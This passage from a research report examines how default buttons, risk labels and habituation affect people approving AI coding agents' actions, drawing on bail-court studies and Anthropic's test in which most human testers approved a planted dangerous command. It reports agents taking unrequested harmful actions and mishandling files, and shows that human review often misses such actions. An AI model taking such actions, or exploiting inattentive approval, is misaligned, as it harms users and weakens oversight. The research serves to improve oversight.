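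Update was the most accurate arrangement, but most of its advantage over Baseline did not come from protecting people against anchoring by having them answer first. Participants' first answers, given before they saw the model's estimate for that case, already accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement in the pretrial setting and three-quarters in the loans setting. Green and Chen think that seeing the model's estimates for earlier cases had trained people to make better predictions. An approval prompt might not offer the same training, especially if the developer sees only "approve" or "deny" and not a number.

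### How far the score moved people

Green and Chen measured the model's influence on each answer as

$$I = \frac{p - b}{r - b}$$

where $p$ is the participant's answer, $r$ is the model's estimate and $b$ is the average answer for that case in the Baseline group. Suppose people without the model rate a defendant's risk at 30 percent on average, and the model's estimate is 60 percent. A participant who keeps the pre-filled 60 has an influence of 1. One who changes it to 40 has an influence of one-third, and one who changes it to 30 has an influence of zero. An answer of 20 percent gives a negative value, because it moves away from the model.

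In most conditions, $b$ comes from other people, so a participant who would have answered 60 percent without help still counts as fully influenced. In the Update condition, $b$ is the participant's own first answer, which makes the measurement less noisy.

Green and Chen report influence by the defendant's race, not as one average for each condition. When the model's estimate was above the Baseline average, the plain score had an influence of 0.50 for black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants. In the example above, the 60 percent estimate would raise the predicted risk by 15 points for a black defendant and less than 4 for a white one.

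| | Plain score | Default | Update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gap in influence when the model's estimate is higher | 0.38 | Same direction, not significant | 0.07 |
| Gap in average deviation from the model's estimate | 2.3 points | Significant | 0.6 points, not significant |

The gap of 0.07 in Update was small but statistically significant, probably because the measurement was less noisy. The non-significant result for Default therefore doesn't show that pre-filling the form removed the disparity. The deviation measure suggests that it didn't, because participants still adjusted the pre-filled answers upwards for black defendants relative to white ones.

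People with the pre-filled form also did not rely on the model more when its prediction was better. In the loans setting, the more confident participants in this group were less accurate. Part of the failure to distinguish better predictions from worse ones was unavoidable, because the measure counts a low risk estimate as a bad prediction whenever the person is rearrested, which no participant could have foreseen. But the result is still evidence against expecting users to spot a model's errors from a profile and a number.

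### Changing the decision without changing the estimate

In the 2019 experiment, people only predicted risk. A developer also has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and a displayed score can affect that decision too. Green and Chen's *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021) separated the two steps in an experiment with 2,140 lay people. Seeing a risk score made participants more sensitive to increases in perceived risk when deciding whether to detain a defendant. In decisions about government home improvement loans, it made them more cautious at every level of perceived risk, and they granted 8.3 percent less aid.

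A risk label might change a developer's decision without anchoring their estimate of harm or keeping them from looking at the command. For example, two developers might both put the chance of harm at 10 percent, but only the one who saw the label might deny the command, perhaps because the label made danger seem more important than finishing the job.

Accuracy can hide this kind of change. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two kinds of case apart from how much evidence they require. For a developer, let $H$ be the share of dangerous commands denied and $F$ the share of harmless commands denied. Then

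$$d' = Z(H) - Z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(H) + Z(F)]$$

where $Z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A developer who denies 90 percent of dangerous commands and 30 percent of harmless ones has the same sensitivity ($d' = 1.81$) as one who denies 70 percent and 10 percent. If half the commands are dangerous, both are right 80 percent of the time. But the first has a criterion $c$ of −0.38 and the second +0.38, so the first denies on less evidence.

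Benk and Miller had 290 people judge whether a theme was present in a set of words, with help from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. A recommendation lowered the criterion by 0.19 compared with no help, and adding an explanation lowered it by 0.34. People who could explore the evidence without seeing a recommendation did not differ significantly from the unaided group. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the designs. Participants who saw only recommendations decided fastest, averaging 29 seconds, compared with 49 for those who explored the evidence.

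It is less clear whether this shift is harmful. Without help, participants were very reluctant to answer that a theme was present, so the recommendations moved them closer to neutral. If users denied commands on less evidence in an approval prompt, they would stop more dangerous commands but also more harmless ones.

People who knew more about the task were better at telling the cases apart, but their criterion was no different. Benk and Miller take this to mean that experts are as susceptible as novices. But all their participants were lay people, so they compared better and worse puzzle solvers. The finding that the pathologists relied on the AI less as they gained experience is more relevant to professionals, though it comes from only 28 people.

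### When correcting the answer takes work

Green and Chen's participants could change a pre-filled answer with one click. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) varied how much work a correction took. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a value, supposedly from an AI, which participants marked as correct or incorrect. To reject a value, half of the participants only had to mark it incorrect, while the others also had to find the correct value and type it in.

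Participants who had to supply the correct value made fewer corrections, accepting more of both the wrong values and the right ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 percent compared with 66, but the difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues controlled for other factors.

The extra work therefore changed the kind of mistakes people made more than the number. This would be dangerous when most defaults are right, because making overrides harder would prevent many needless changes, so accuracy could rise even as people became less likely to correct the few wrong defaults.

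Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants did not meaningfully help, just as payment had failed to reduce anchoring. Whether the AI's first three values were all correct or all wrong made no clear difference to how people treated the next seven. People with a favourable view of AI overlooked more of its errors. Participants caught 82 percent of misspelled numbers, but only 31 percent of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. A developer checking a default may similarly notice a wrong file name but miss a command that is dangerous for a subtler reason.

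*Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people composing text with AI suggestions already on the page, reports that participants tended to keep text that matched their views or at least did not contradict them. Writing with an AI is a looser parallel, but if developers treat a highlighted "Approve" in the same way, they will accept it unless something in the command looks obviously wrong.

### When people rely too little

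In other experiments, people reject advice they should have taken. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) describes a task in which participants knew the AI was right 85 percent of the time. A treatment meant to raise concern about how they would look made them follow the AI 4.5 percentage points less often. The answers they substituted were right only about 25 percent of the time, 60 points below the AI's rate. Making such substitutions in an additional 4.5 percent of cases should lower overall accuracy by 2.7 points, which is the drop the experiment found.

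Participants in Agarwal and colleagues' study also gave an AI too little weight. So did Green and Chen's participants, who would have been more accurate if they had copied the model every time. A confirmation dialog can therefore lead people to rely on the model both too much and too little. A developer may approve commands after only glancing at a highlighted "Approve", then dismiss a well-founded "Deny" because it blocks something they want done.

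### Four outcomes, and why the acceptance rate hides them

Measuring reliance requires knowing whether each default was right, as well as whether the person kept it.

| | Person keeps the default | Person overrides it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Default is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate override |

The acceptance rate counts everything in the left-hand column, so it combines appropriate reliance with over-reliance. As an invented example, suppose two developers each answer 1,000 prompts, where the default is right in 900 and wrong in 100.

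| | Right defaults kept | Wrong defaults kept | Acceptance rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer who reads the commands | 890 of 900 | 10 of 100 | 90% |
| Developer who answers without reading | 810 of 900 | 90 of 100 | 90% |

The two developers have the same acceptance rate, but the first catches 90 of the wrong defaults and the second catches 10. The second also overrides 90 correct defaults, which no one could tell from the acceptance rate.

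If the model's error rate is known, a very high acceptance rate can show that a developer is missing errors. If 10 percent of defaults are wrong and the developer keeps 97 percent of all defaults, the developer kept a wrong default in at least 7 percent of prompts. If only one default in 1,000 is wrong, a developer with the same acceptance rate could be catching every error or none.

High acceptance can also come from selective attention. In a study of eight people using an AI tool for animated sketches, *OmniScribble* (2026) reports that participants accepted most proposals immediately, but five intervened at least once, and they seemed to do so when a correction looked worth the effort.

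Someone who keeps a wrong default isn't necessarily over-relying on it, because they might have made the same mistake without it. Rosbach and colleagues addressed this by recording each expert's own answer first. Researchers could also give a comparison group the same prompts without a default.

For approval prompts, the researcher also has to plant commands whose danger is already known, because ordinary logs don't record which defaults were wrong. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) describes a similar design for AI writing advice, in which students accept or reject four sound and four flawed suggestions. Because the quality of each suggestion is known, the researcher can fill in all four cells of the table. But people who see a flawed suggestion half the time may become more suspicious than a developer who sees one wrong default in 1,000, so a realistic test needs rare errors and therefore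 many prompts.

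## Blame and justification: what it costs to override the default

In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, going against advice can bring a penalty that doesn't depend on what a person believes about the danger. In practice, that penalty may be blame for an override that turns out badly, or the work of justifying every override in writing, including the correct ones.

Most of the evidence comes from American bail courts, where a judge decides within minutes whether someone just arrested must post money to leave jail. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) describe a common belief that voters punish a judge for releasing someone who then commits a crime, but may not notice when the judge jails someone harmless. Approval prompts have a similar imbalance in which mistakes get noticed.

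### How advice provides cover

Albright models a judge who cares about the blame attached to each outcome. The judge sets money bail when

$$\Pr(m)\,c_m > \Pr(d)\,c_d$$

Here $\Pr(m)$ is the chance that a defendant released without money bail misses court or is rearrested, and $c_m$ is the blame the judge expects if that happens. $\Pr(d)$ is the chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail, and $c_d$ is how bad that outcome is for the judge.

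Suppose the right-hand side is 2 and $c_m$ is 10 (invented numbers). The judge then sets money bail whenever the chance of misconduct is above 20 percent. Now suppose a law recommends release, and the judge can cite it to critics. If this lowers $c_m$ to 6, the cut-off rises to 33 percent. A defendant whose risk the judge puts at 25 percent is now released without money bail, although the judge's estimate hasn't changed.

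Albright gives anecdotes of officials both deflecting blame and attracting it. During New York City's bail reforms, judges routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. A Milwaukee district attorney faced calls for removal over low bail for a man who later committed a lethal crime, partly because the bail was out of line with the man's risk assessment. These anecdotes show that people think about advice in terms of blame, but not how often blame changes their decisions.

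### What Kentucky changed in June 2011

The Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment was a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions, mostly about criminal history. A pending case, for example, added seven points. Officers converted the total into a risk level of low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24). Within 24 hours of booking, an officer phoned a judge and described the defendant and the alleged incident. The officer could also mention the risk level.

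House Bill 463 took effect on 8 June 2011, after a decade of growth in the state's jails and prisons. It made the risk level a mandatory part of the judge's phone conversation with the officer, but left the checklist unchanged. It recommended release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for those at high risk. A judge who wanted money bail despite the recommendation had to give a reason, but saying "flight risk" to the officer was enough.

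The law is worded more strongly than that procedure suggests. Under *Pretrial release and bail options*, a section of the Kentucky Revised Statutes, the court "shall order" the release of a defendant who poses a low risk of flight, is likely to appear and is not likely to be a danger to others. But under the same section the court must consider whether the defendant is a flight risk or a danger, so a reluctant judge can deny release by finding that the defendant is one or the other.

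The legislature also set its threshold far from existing practice. About 90 percent of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been granting release without money bail in fewer than a third. To match that practice, the legislature would have had to set the cutoff for recommending release at 4 points instead of 14.

Judges could already learn a defendant's risk level before the reform, so the recommendation gave them no new information. If advice works only by informing people, judges' decisions should have stayed the same. If it reduces the consequences judges face for some mistakes, release without money bail should have become more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants and stayed the same for high-risk ones.

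### Separating the recommendation from the score

Albright used about 131,000 first bail decisions from between March 2011 and June 2013, when the scoring method stayed the same. The 2011 act also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for some minor offences, so Albright excluded those offences.

In one comparison, release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points among low- and moderate-risk cases, from a base of 31 percent, with no similar jump among high-risk cases. This increase is the raw effect of about 50 percent. Judges became more lenient at every score from 0 to 13.

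The other comparison is between defendants just below and just above the line separating moderate from high risk. Their scores are nearly the same, but only those below the line have a recommendation for release. After the reform, release without money bail was 12.7 percentage points more common just below the line than just above it. Part of that gap arose because "moderate" sounds better than "high" and because defendants just above the line were more likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the reform, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 points attributable to the recommendation, an increase of about 40 percent on a base of 16 percent.

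Even this figure could be too high. Before June 2011 officers didn't have to mention the risk level, so some judges may have started using the score and the recommendation at the same time. To estimate how many, Albright turned to the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. Crossing that line changed the rate of release without money bail by 7.9 points before the reform and 9.9 points after it. The ratio implies that judges were already using risk levels in about 80 percent of cases. Allowing for the other 20 percent gives

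$$R = 6.2 - 0.2\,L$$

where $R$ is the effect of the recommendation and $L$ is the effect of the label at the moderate–high line, both in percentage points. The data put $L$ between 0 and 8.1, so $R$ is between 4.6 and 6.2 points. That is the adjusted effect of 30 to 40 percent for marginal cases. The range reflects only the uncertainty about $L$. Sampling error would widen it, particularly because the data from before the reform cover less than three months.

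Albright's simplest and most persuasive test covers people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors: no missed court dates, pending cases or convictions. A judge who hears this on the phone doesn't need a label to know that the risk is low. Release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent.

Blame is a less certain explanation. Judges may have complied because they thought they should follow a new law, or because they learned from it how much risk the state would accept. They also had to start giving a reason for deviating, though a very short one. Albright's results are consistent with reduced liability but don't separate it from these other explanations. No legislature has endorsed the highlighted button in a coding tool, so the Kentucky figures may overstate how much the button would influence users.

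Two studies that Albright cites also suggest that recommendations influence decisions. Bushway, Owens and Piehl found that judges' sentences varied with guideline recommendations even when those recommendations contained calculation errors. Hausman found that release rates in US immigration detention fell by half after the agency's risk tool stopped recommending release, although the tool's predictions changed at the same time.

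### Why most recommendations still failed

Stevenson and Doleac give a very different account of the same reform. They report that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose only from 63 to 67 percent, when full compliance would have added 37 points. Within a couple of years, that share was lower than before the reform. The median judge released only 37 percent of these defendants without money bail, overruling the presumption about two-thirds of the time. Some judges followed it in more than 70 percent of cases, while others almost never did.

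Much of the conflict comes from measuring different things.

| Low- and moderate-risk defendants | Before the reform | After the reform |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge's first decision requires no money (Albright) | 31% | About 46% |
| Defendant gets out before trial (Stevenson and Doleac) | 63% | 67% |

Defendants can also get out of jail by paying bail. If the reform spared 15 more defendants in every 100 from money bail, but 11 of those 15 would have paid it anyway, only four more people would leave jail. This estimate is rough because the two analyses cover different cases and periods. It is plausible, though, because judges may have dropped money bail mainly for people whose bail would have been low.

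The recommendation had a large effect on judges' choices, but a 50 percent increase from a low base still left most decisions unchanged. Even after the increase, judges followed it in only 46 percent of cases and overruled it in the rest.

The effect also faded. The Intercept (2020) reports Stevenson's finding that release without posting bail rose by 13 points in the months after the reform, close to Albright's estimate for nearly the same outcome. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared, and Stevenson said judges were "going back to their prior ways". Albright's data stop in June 2013 and miss most of this decline. Kentucky also replaced the checklist with a different tool in July 2013, so judges were not getting exactly the same advice in the later period.

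Judges in Virginia overrode at a similar rate. In 2002, the state adopted a sentencing tool to identify the lowest-risk 25 percent of nonviolent offenders and divert them from prison or jail. According to Stevenson and Doleac, the median judge diverted only about 40 percent of the people the tool recommended for diversion. Diversion among all eligible offenders fell from 34 to 33 percent.

These override rates are far higher than any seen with agents' approval prompts, and the direction of the advice may help explain why. Kentucky and Virginia recommended leniency, which gives judges some protection from blame but still leaves them exposed if a released person commits a violent crime. Judges who follow strict advice don't take that risk. Stevenson and Doleac contrast both states with New Jersey, where jail populations fell sharply after a broad bail reform that included a risk tool. Governors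 who supported the reform appoint the judges there, but so much changed at once that nobody can attribute the fall to the tool alone.

A bill drafted for the Kentucky General Assembly (2025) would let courts hold eligible defendants on money bail only if their cases met set requirements. This would turn part of the recommendation into a rule.

### Whether overrides help

A high override rate would be good if the recommendations people overrode were wrong. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tested whether this was true of bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, who see a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain.

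A judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct, because more defendants are free to commit it. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 70 percent of defendants, for example, they compared the results with those of releasing the 70 percent with the lowest risk scores. Nobody knows what the defendants a judge detained would have done if released, but cases reach judges in this city more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate the missing outcomes from similar defendants whom other judges had released.

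Overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Nearly 70 percent did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The remaining 10 percent did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. They were hard to identify because they overrode it about as often as the others, at similar scores and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. Age, politics and experience didn't distinguish them either, although they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

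The better judges seem to have differed from the weaker ones in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Such an arrest is almost no evidence about the next defendant, but it vividly reminds judges of what they can be blamed for.

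Studies in other settings give mixed results. Angelova and colleagues cite Hoffman, Kahn and Li, who found that hiring managers who overrode more often made worse hires. They also cite Finkelstein and colleagues, who found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know more.

If most overrides are mistakes, discouraging them should improve the average decision. But it would also deter the minority of people who are right to override, and their override rates wouldn't reveal who they are. Developers' overrides may be right more often than judges', because a judge is predicting the same thing as a bail algorithm, whereas a developer also knows what they meant to authorise.

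### Overriding before an election

The blame explanation predicts that people will follow advice more closely when others are watching. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards.

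The timing suggests that pressure changed their behaviour, since judges are unlikely to have gained trust in an algorithm in October and lost it by December. But the judges may not have been considering the recommendation at all. Stevenson and Doleac note that judges tend to sentence more harshly as re-election approaches, and a generally harsher judge would also detain more high-risk defendants.

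Misconduct rates barely changed, which weakens the case that fear of blame will improve the use of algorithms. If most overrides are mistakes, following the advice more often should have reduced misconduct. Perhaps too few decisions changed for the difference to show, or perhaps the judges gave up some good overrides along with the bad ones.

*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, reports that judges under pressure from heavy caseloads and public scrutiny invoked scores selectively in pretrial hearings to justify punitive decisions. A high score is useful to a judge who already wants to detain a defendant, but a low score seems to offer less protection from blame to a judge who wants to release one.

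An employer that reviews its developers' approvals could produce the same pattern. If a log records that "Deny" was highlighted, and a manager reads that log after an incident, developers have a reason to choose "Deny" even when they think it is wrong.

### A recommendation that the judge could ignore

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed early data from what they describe as the first randomised trial of a risk assessment's effect on judges' real decisions. In the trial, court staff in Dane County, Wisconsin, gave the judge a printout only when the case number ended in an even digit. The printout showed three risk scores, a recommendation, and the defendant's age and criminal history. The judge could accept, modify or ignore the advice.

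The results for the first 1,891 cases were almost identical in the two groups.

| Judge's decision | No printout | Printout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release on a signed promise, no money | 705 | 705 |
| Smaller cash bond (up to about $1,000) | 132 | 130 |
| Larger cash bond | 106 | 113 |

The printout may have had opposite effects within these totals, making decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores. Imai and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, and it came from the first year of a trial that assigned cases for 30 months.

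Although the trial was randomised, it doesn't refute Albright's estimate. The printout combined scores with a recommendation, so their effects could have offset each other, and no new statute backed the advice in Wisconsin. Kentucky's legislature was also pushing judges to depart far from their usual practice, while in Dane County about three-quarters of defendants were already being released without paying, with or without the printout. The comparison suggests that giving advice to an experienced decision-maker doesn't automatically have an effect. A default probably won't change much unless it is backed by authority, effort or some threat of blame.

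### Reasons required for only one answer

Overriding the default took almost no effort in Kentucky's phone calls, but other rules in the state require more. For certain drug charges, the Kentucky Revised Statutes (2011) make release without money bail the default, and a judge who refuses it must document the reasons in a written order. The statutes have a similar rule for defendants who earn credit towards their bail for time spent in jail. Both rules protect the defendant's liberty by requiring written reasons only for a refusal.

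The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool recommends migrants for particular immigration decisions or enforcement action. Training materials refer to its use in deportations and in setting the conditions of immigration bail. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, which draws on documents the campaign group obtained through a year of freedom of information requests, reports that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than to change an acceptance.

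Privacy International argues that officials with backlogs and targets will rubber-stamp the recommendations because that is less work. The Home Office disputes this. In a statement quoted by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, it says that a member of staff considers every recommendation, can accept or reject it, and has no target for either. This answers a claim that officials are openly pressured to accept recommendations, but the explanation box would still slow down rejections.

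The group complained to the regulator in August 2025. Its *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* also covers a tool for reviewing electronic monitoring. Computer Weekly reports that in the 94-page submission, the group objects to "design nudges" that encourage caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. Whether such a review counts as real human involvement is partly a legal question.

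Privacy International doesn't give an acceptance rate, so rubber-stamping is a reasonable worry but not yet an established finding. The experiment by Beck and colleagues indirectly supports that worry, since people accepted more wrong values when rejecting one meant typing in a correction. Privacy International also reports that Home Office records have listed thousands of people with the wrong name, photograph or immigration status, which adds to the concern. An official who notices such an error has to write an explanation to reject the recommendation, while one who misses it can simply accept.

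## Many prompts in a row: habituation and ways to ask less often

Blame and paperwork can only deter someone who is considering an override, and a developer answering the fiftieth prompt of the afternoon may be responding without thinking. Psychologists explain habituation as a form of learning. A person forms a mental model of a warning on first seeing it, and the brain automatically compares later warnings with that model and responds less when they match. Because this happens unconsciously, intending to stay alert may not prevent it, which would fit Skitka's finding that adding the word "Verify" to instructions made no difference.

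*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) found that activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply by the second time people saw a warning. For *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues showed 15 people the same 40 security warnings four times a day for five days, and tracked their eyes and brain activity. On average, people's eyes rested on 9.1 points on a warning on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Their attention partly recovered overnight.

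Their second experiment measured behaviour. For three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked three apps each weekday on their own phones, using an app store that the researchers secretly ran. The instructions ruled out apps with any of four permissions, such as charging purchases to a credit card, and the students had to pass a quiz on these before they started. They saw about five permission warnings a day. Among students whose warnings always looked the same, the share of forbidden apps they refused fell from 87 to 55 percent. (It fell only to 76 percent when the warning's appearance kept changing.)

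The students knew the right answer throughout, so ignorance doesn't explain the decline. Some may have noticed that nothing bad happened after they installed a forbidden app and concluded that the rule didn't matter. The experiment can't fully separate this kind of learning about the risk from a loss of attention, but the brain and eye measurements make a loss of attention a likely part of the explanation.

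In Vance and colleagues' statistical model, a day's rest raised the odds of refusing a forbidden app by about as much as 29 further warnings lowered them. The estimate is very imprecise, but a coding agent can easily produce 29 prompts in a morning.

*When information security depends on font size* notes that habituation can also spread to warnings people have never seen, if they look like familiar ones. In a browser study that Vance and colleagues cite, people remembered how they had answered earlier warnings and gave the same answer to new ones, even when the risk had changed. A developer who has approved hundreds of dialogs for listing a folder may likewise approve a force-push out of habit, because its dialog looks almost the same.

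*A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy* (2026) describes a 2019 replication of a study on warning habituation. The replication apparently failed to reproduce the original data, but the two studies are hard to compare because the replication added a payment and used a different statistical test.

### When the default takes over

Suppose a developer reads a share $a$ of the prompts for dangerous commands and refuses a share $r$ of those they read. They answer the rest by pressing Return. If the dialog pre-selects "Deny" for a share $s$ of dangerous commands, the share that the developer stops is

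$$a\,r + (1-a)\,s$$

Suppose a developer stops 90 percent of dangerous commands when they read the prompt ($r = 0.9$) and a share $s$ when they accept the default without reading. If "Approve" is always the default, $s$ is zero, so the developer stops 45 percent of dangerous commands when reading half the prompts and 4.5 percent when reading one in 20. If a classifier sets the default and $s$ is 0.89, the developer stops about 89 percent in both cases. But when they read only one prompt in 20, nearly all of that protection comes from the classifier.

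Pre-selecting "Deny" to prevent careless approvals assumes that inattentive developers press Enter whichever option is selected. They might instead have learned to choose "Approve" wherever it is, in which case the "Deny" default only adds a keystroke. In Claude Code, where Enter means "yes", both habits produce the same answer, so approval logs don't show which habit people have. Telling them apart would require an experiment that changes the default.

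Moving the default could also change the habit. A developer who presses Return and finds that the command didn't run will probably look more closely at the next prompt, or learn to press a different key. In the earlier example with one dangerous action in 1,000, about five out of six "Deny" defaults were wrong, so the developer would mostly learn to override them.

### Anthropic's test of human approvers

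The most direct evidence about approval prompts comes from a study that Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

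The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to calculate how many commands fall into each combination of their decisions.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

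Human review would have added little to the classifier, as the right-hand column shows. Testers caught 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, about 5 percent, compared with 15 percent of those it blocked. People and the classifier seem to have had trouble with some of the same commands. A dialog with a risk-driven default would highlight "Approve" for those 116 commands, and testers caught very few of them even without knowing the classifier's verdict.

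Early in a session, testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts they blocked about 5 percent, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous prompt. If people who click quickly are more likely to reach their fiftieth prompt, part of the drop reflects a change in who was answering rather than habituation.

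Habituation during the session also explains only a small part of the failures. Even early on, about five out of six testers approved the dangerous command. They may have brought the habit from their everyday work, failed to understand the command, or cared little about a machine that wasn't theirs. Showing fewer prompts would not help with the last two causes.

The study has other limits. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. It doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier stopped in this test, and a classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053. The classifier's error rate on harmless commands was low in earlier tests on employees' work. The study compared a model acting alone with people answering prompts. No group saw a risk label or a highlighted "Deny", so the study can't show how many of the 800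 commands a different default would have stopped.

The difference was in the same direction in real Claude Code sessions that Anthropic flagged and had a model re-grade. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a harmful action of production-level severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. These sessions weren't artificial, but users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

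### Approving prompts and rejecting plans

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, so they are clearly willing to say no to the agent. Some of the gap may not reflect inattention to permission prompts, because a user may reject a plan just to improve it. Still, plans come up less often than permission prompts, describe the work in ordinary language, and concern something the developer understands better than anyone else.

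Many users stop prompts from appearing. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting certain shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules cover any command that starts Python or another interpreter, which Anthropic considers practically the same as allowing everything. It also reports that 62 percent of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. For these users, the default button often makes no difference because no dialog opens.

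*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information because it showed the command but not its effect on the files. All the reports describe failures, so they can't show how often automatic approval leads to harm, but they suggest why people give up on prompts that appear constantly and explain little.

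### What developers say about their approvals

In a survey for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers who use coding agents how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Sixty-four percent answered "often" or "very often" for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21 percent for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36 percent for using the internet or connected tools.

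Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote were about as likely as other developers to approve its actions without close review. Among the careful reviewers, 61 percent often approved some type of action this way, compared with 67 percent of the rest, and the difference was not statistically significant. However, developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line record of what changed in a file, approved four types of action less freely. A diff gives a reviewer something concrete to check, which a shell command often doesn't.

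Concern about risk did not reliably lead to closer review either. Most respondents were very or extremely concerned about unsafe commands and leaked secrets. Among respondents who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. Developers working on safety-critical systems also approved most types of action more freely than other developers.

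Heavier users might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, but the association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since a developer who approves freely will see more go wrong, and the survey can't establish the direction. Approving a familiar, low-risk command without close review can also be sensible. Still, the result is evidence that telling developers about accidents won't be enough to make them read the prompts.

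Some of the respondents' attention may have gone to the agent's output instead. Fifty-seven percent watched it and intervened when necessary, most often because the agent had misunderstood the task (65 percent) rather than because it was about to run a risky command (34 percent).

The other survey asked about permission requests directly. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the permission questions.

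| What practitioners reported | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Check requests to write, delete or gain privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim requests | 33.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Refuse blanket permission and prefer to be asked each time | 22.4% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

One interviewee said that careful checking defeats the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". These practitioners probably overstate how carefully they check. Nearly half believed they read requests carefully, while Anthropic's testers refused fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. The two groups were different people in different settings, so the comparison is only suggestive. The answers also show that people pay more attention to some types of action than others, which a risk label is meant to help them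 do.

Code review records show what people did, without relying on their memory, though reviewing code is slower and more deliberate than answering a prompt. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents on GitHub. Pooled across reviewers, approval rose from 27.9 percent in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4 percent in the last, while comments per review fell by 22 percent. Over the same months, approval of human-written code in the same projects declined.

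The agents may simply have written better code by the end. Yu and colleagues found that approval was more closely related to a reviewer's experience than to the date, which counts somewhat against that explanation, but they did not measure code quality directly. They also treat the fall in comments as a sign of reduced effort, though some of the fall may be automatic, since a reviewer who approves a change has less to comment on. A later study, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), also found a behavioural sign of habituation in code review, but not the expected decline in reviewers' language.

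Teams could look for better signs of habituation than approval rates. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests checking whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as often, or spend no longer on complex actions than on simple ones.

### Asking only about flagged actions

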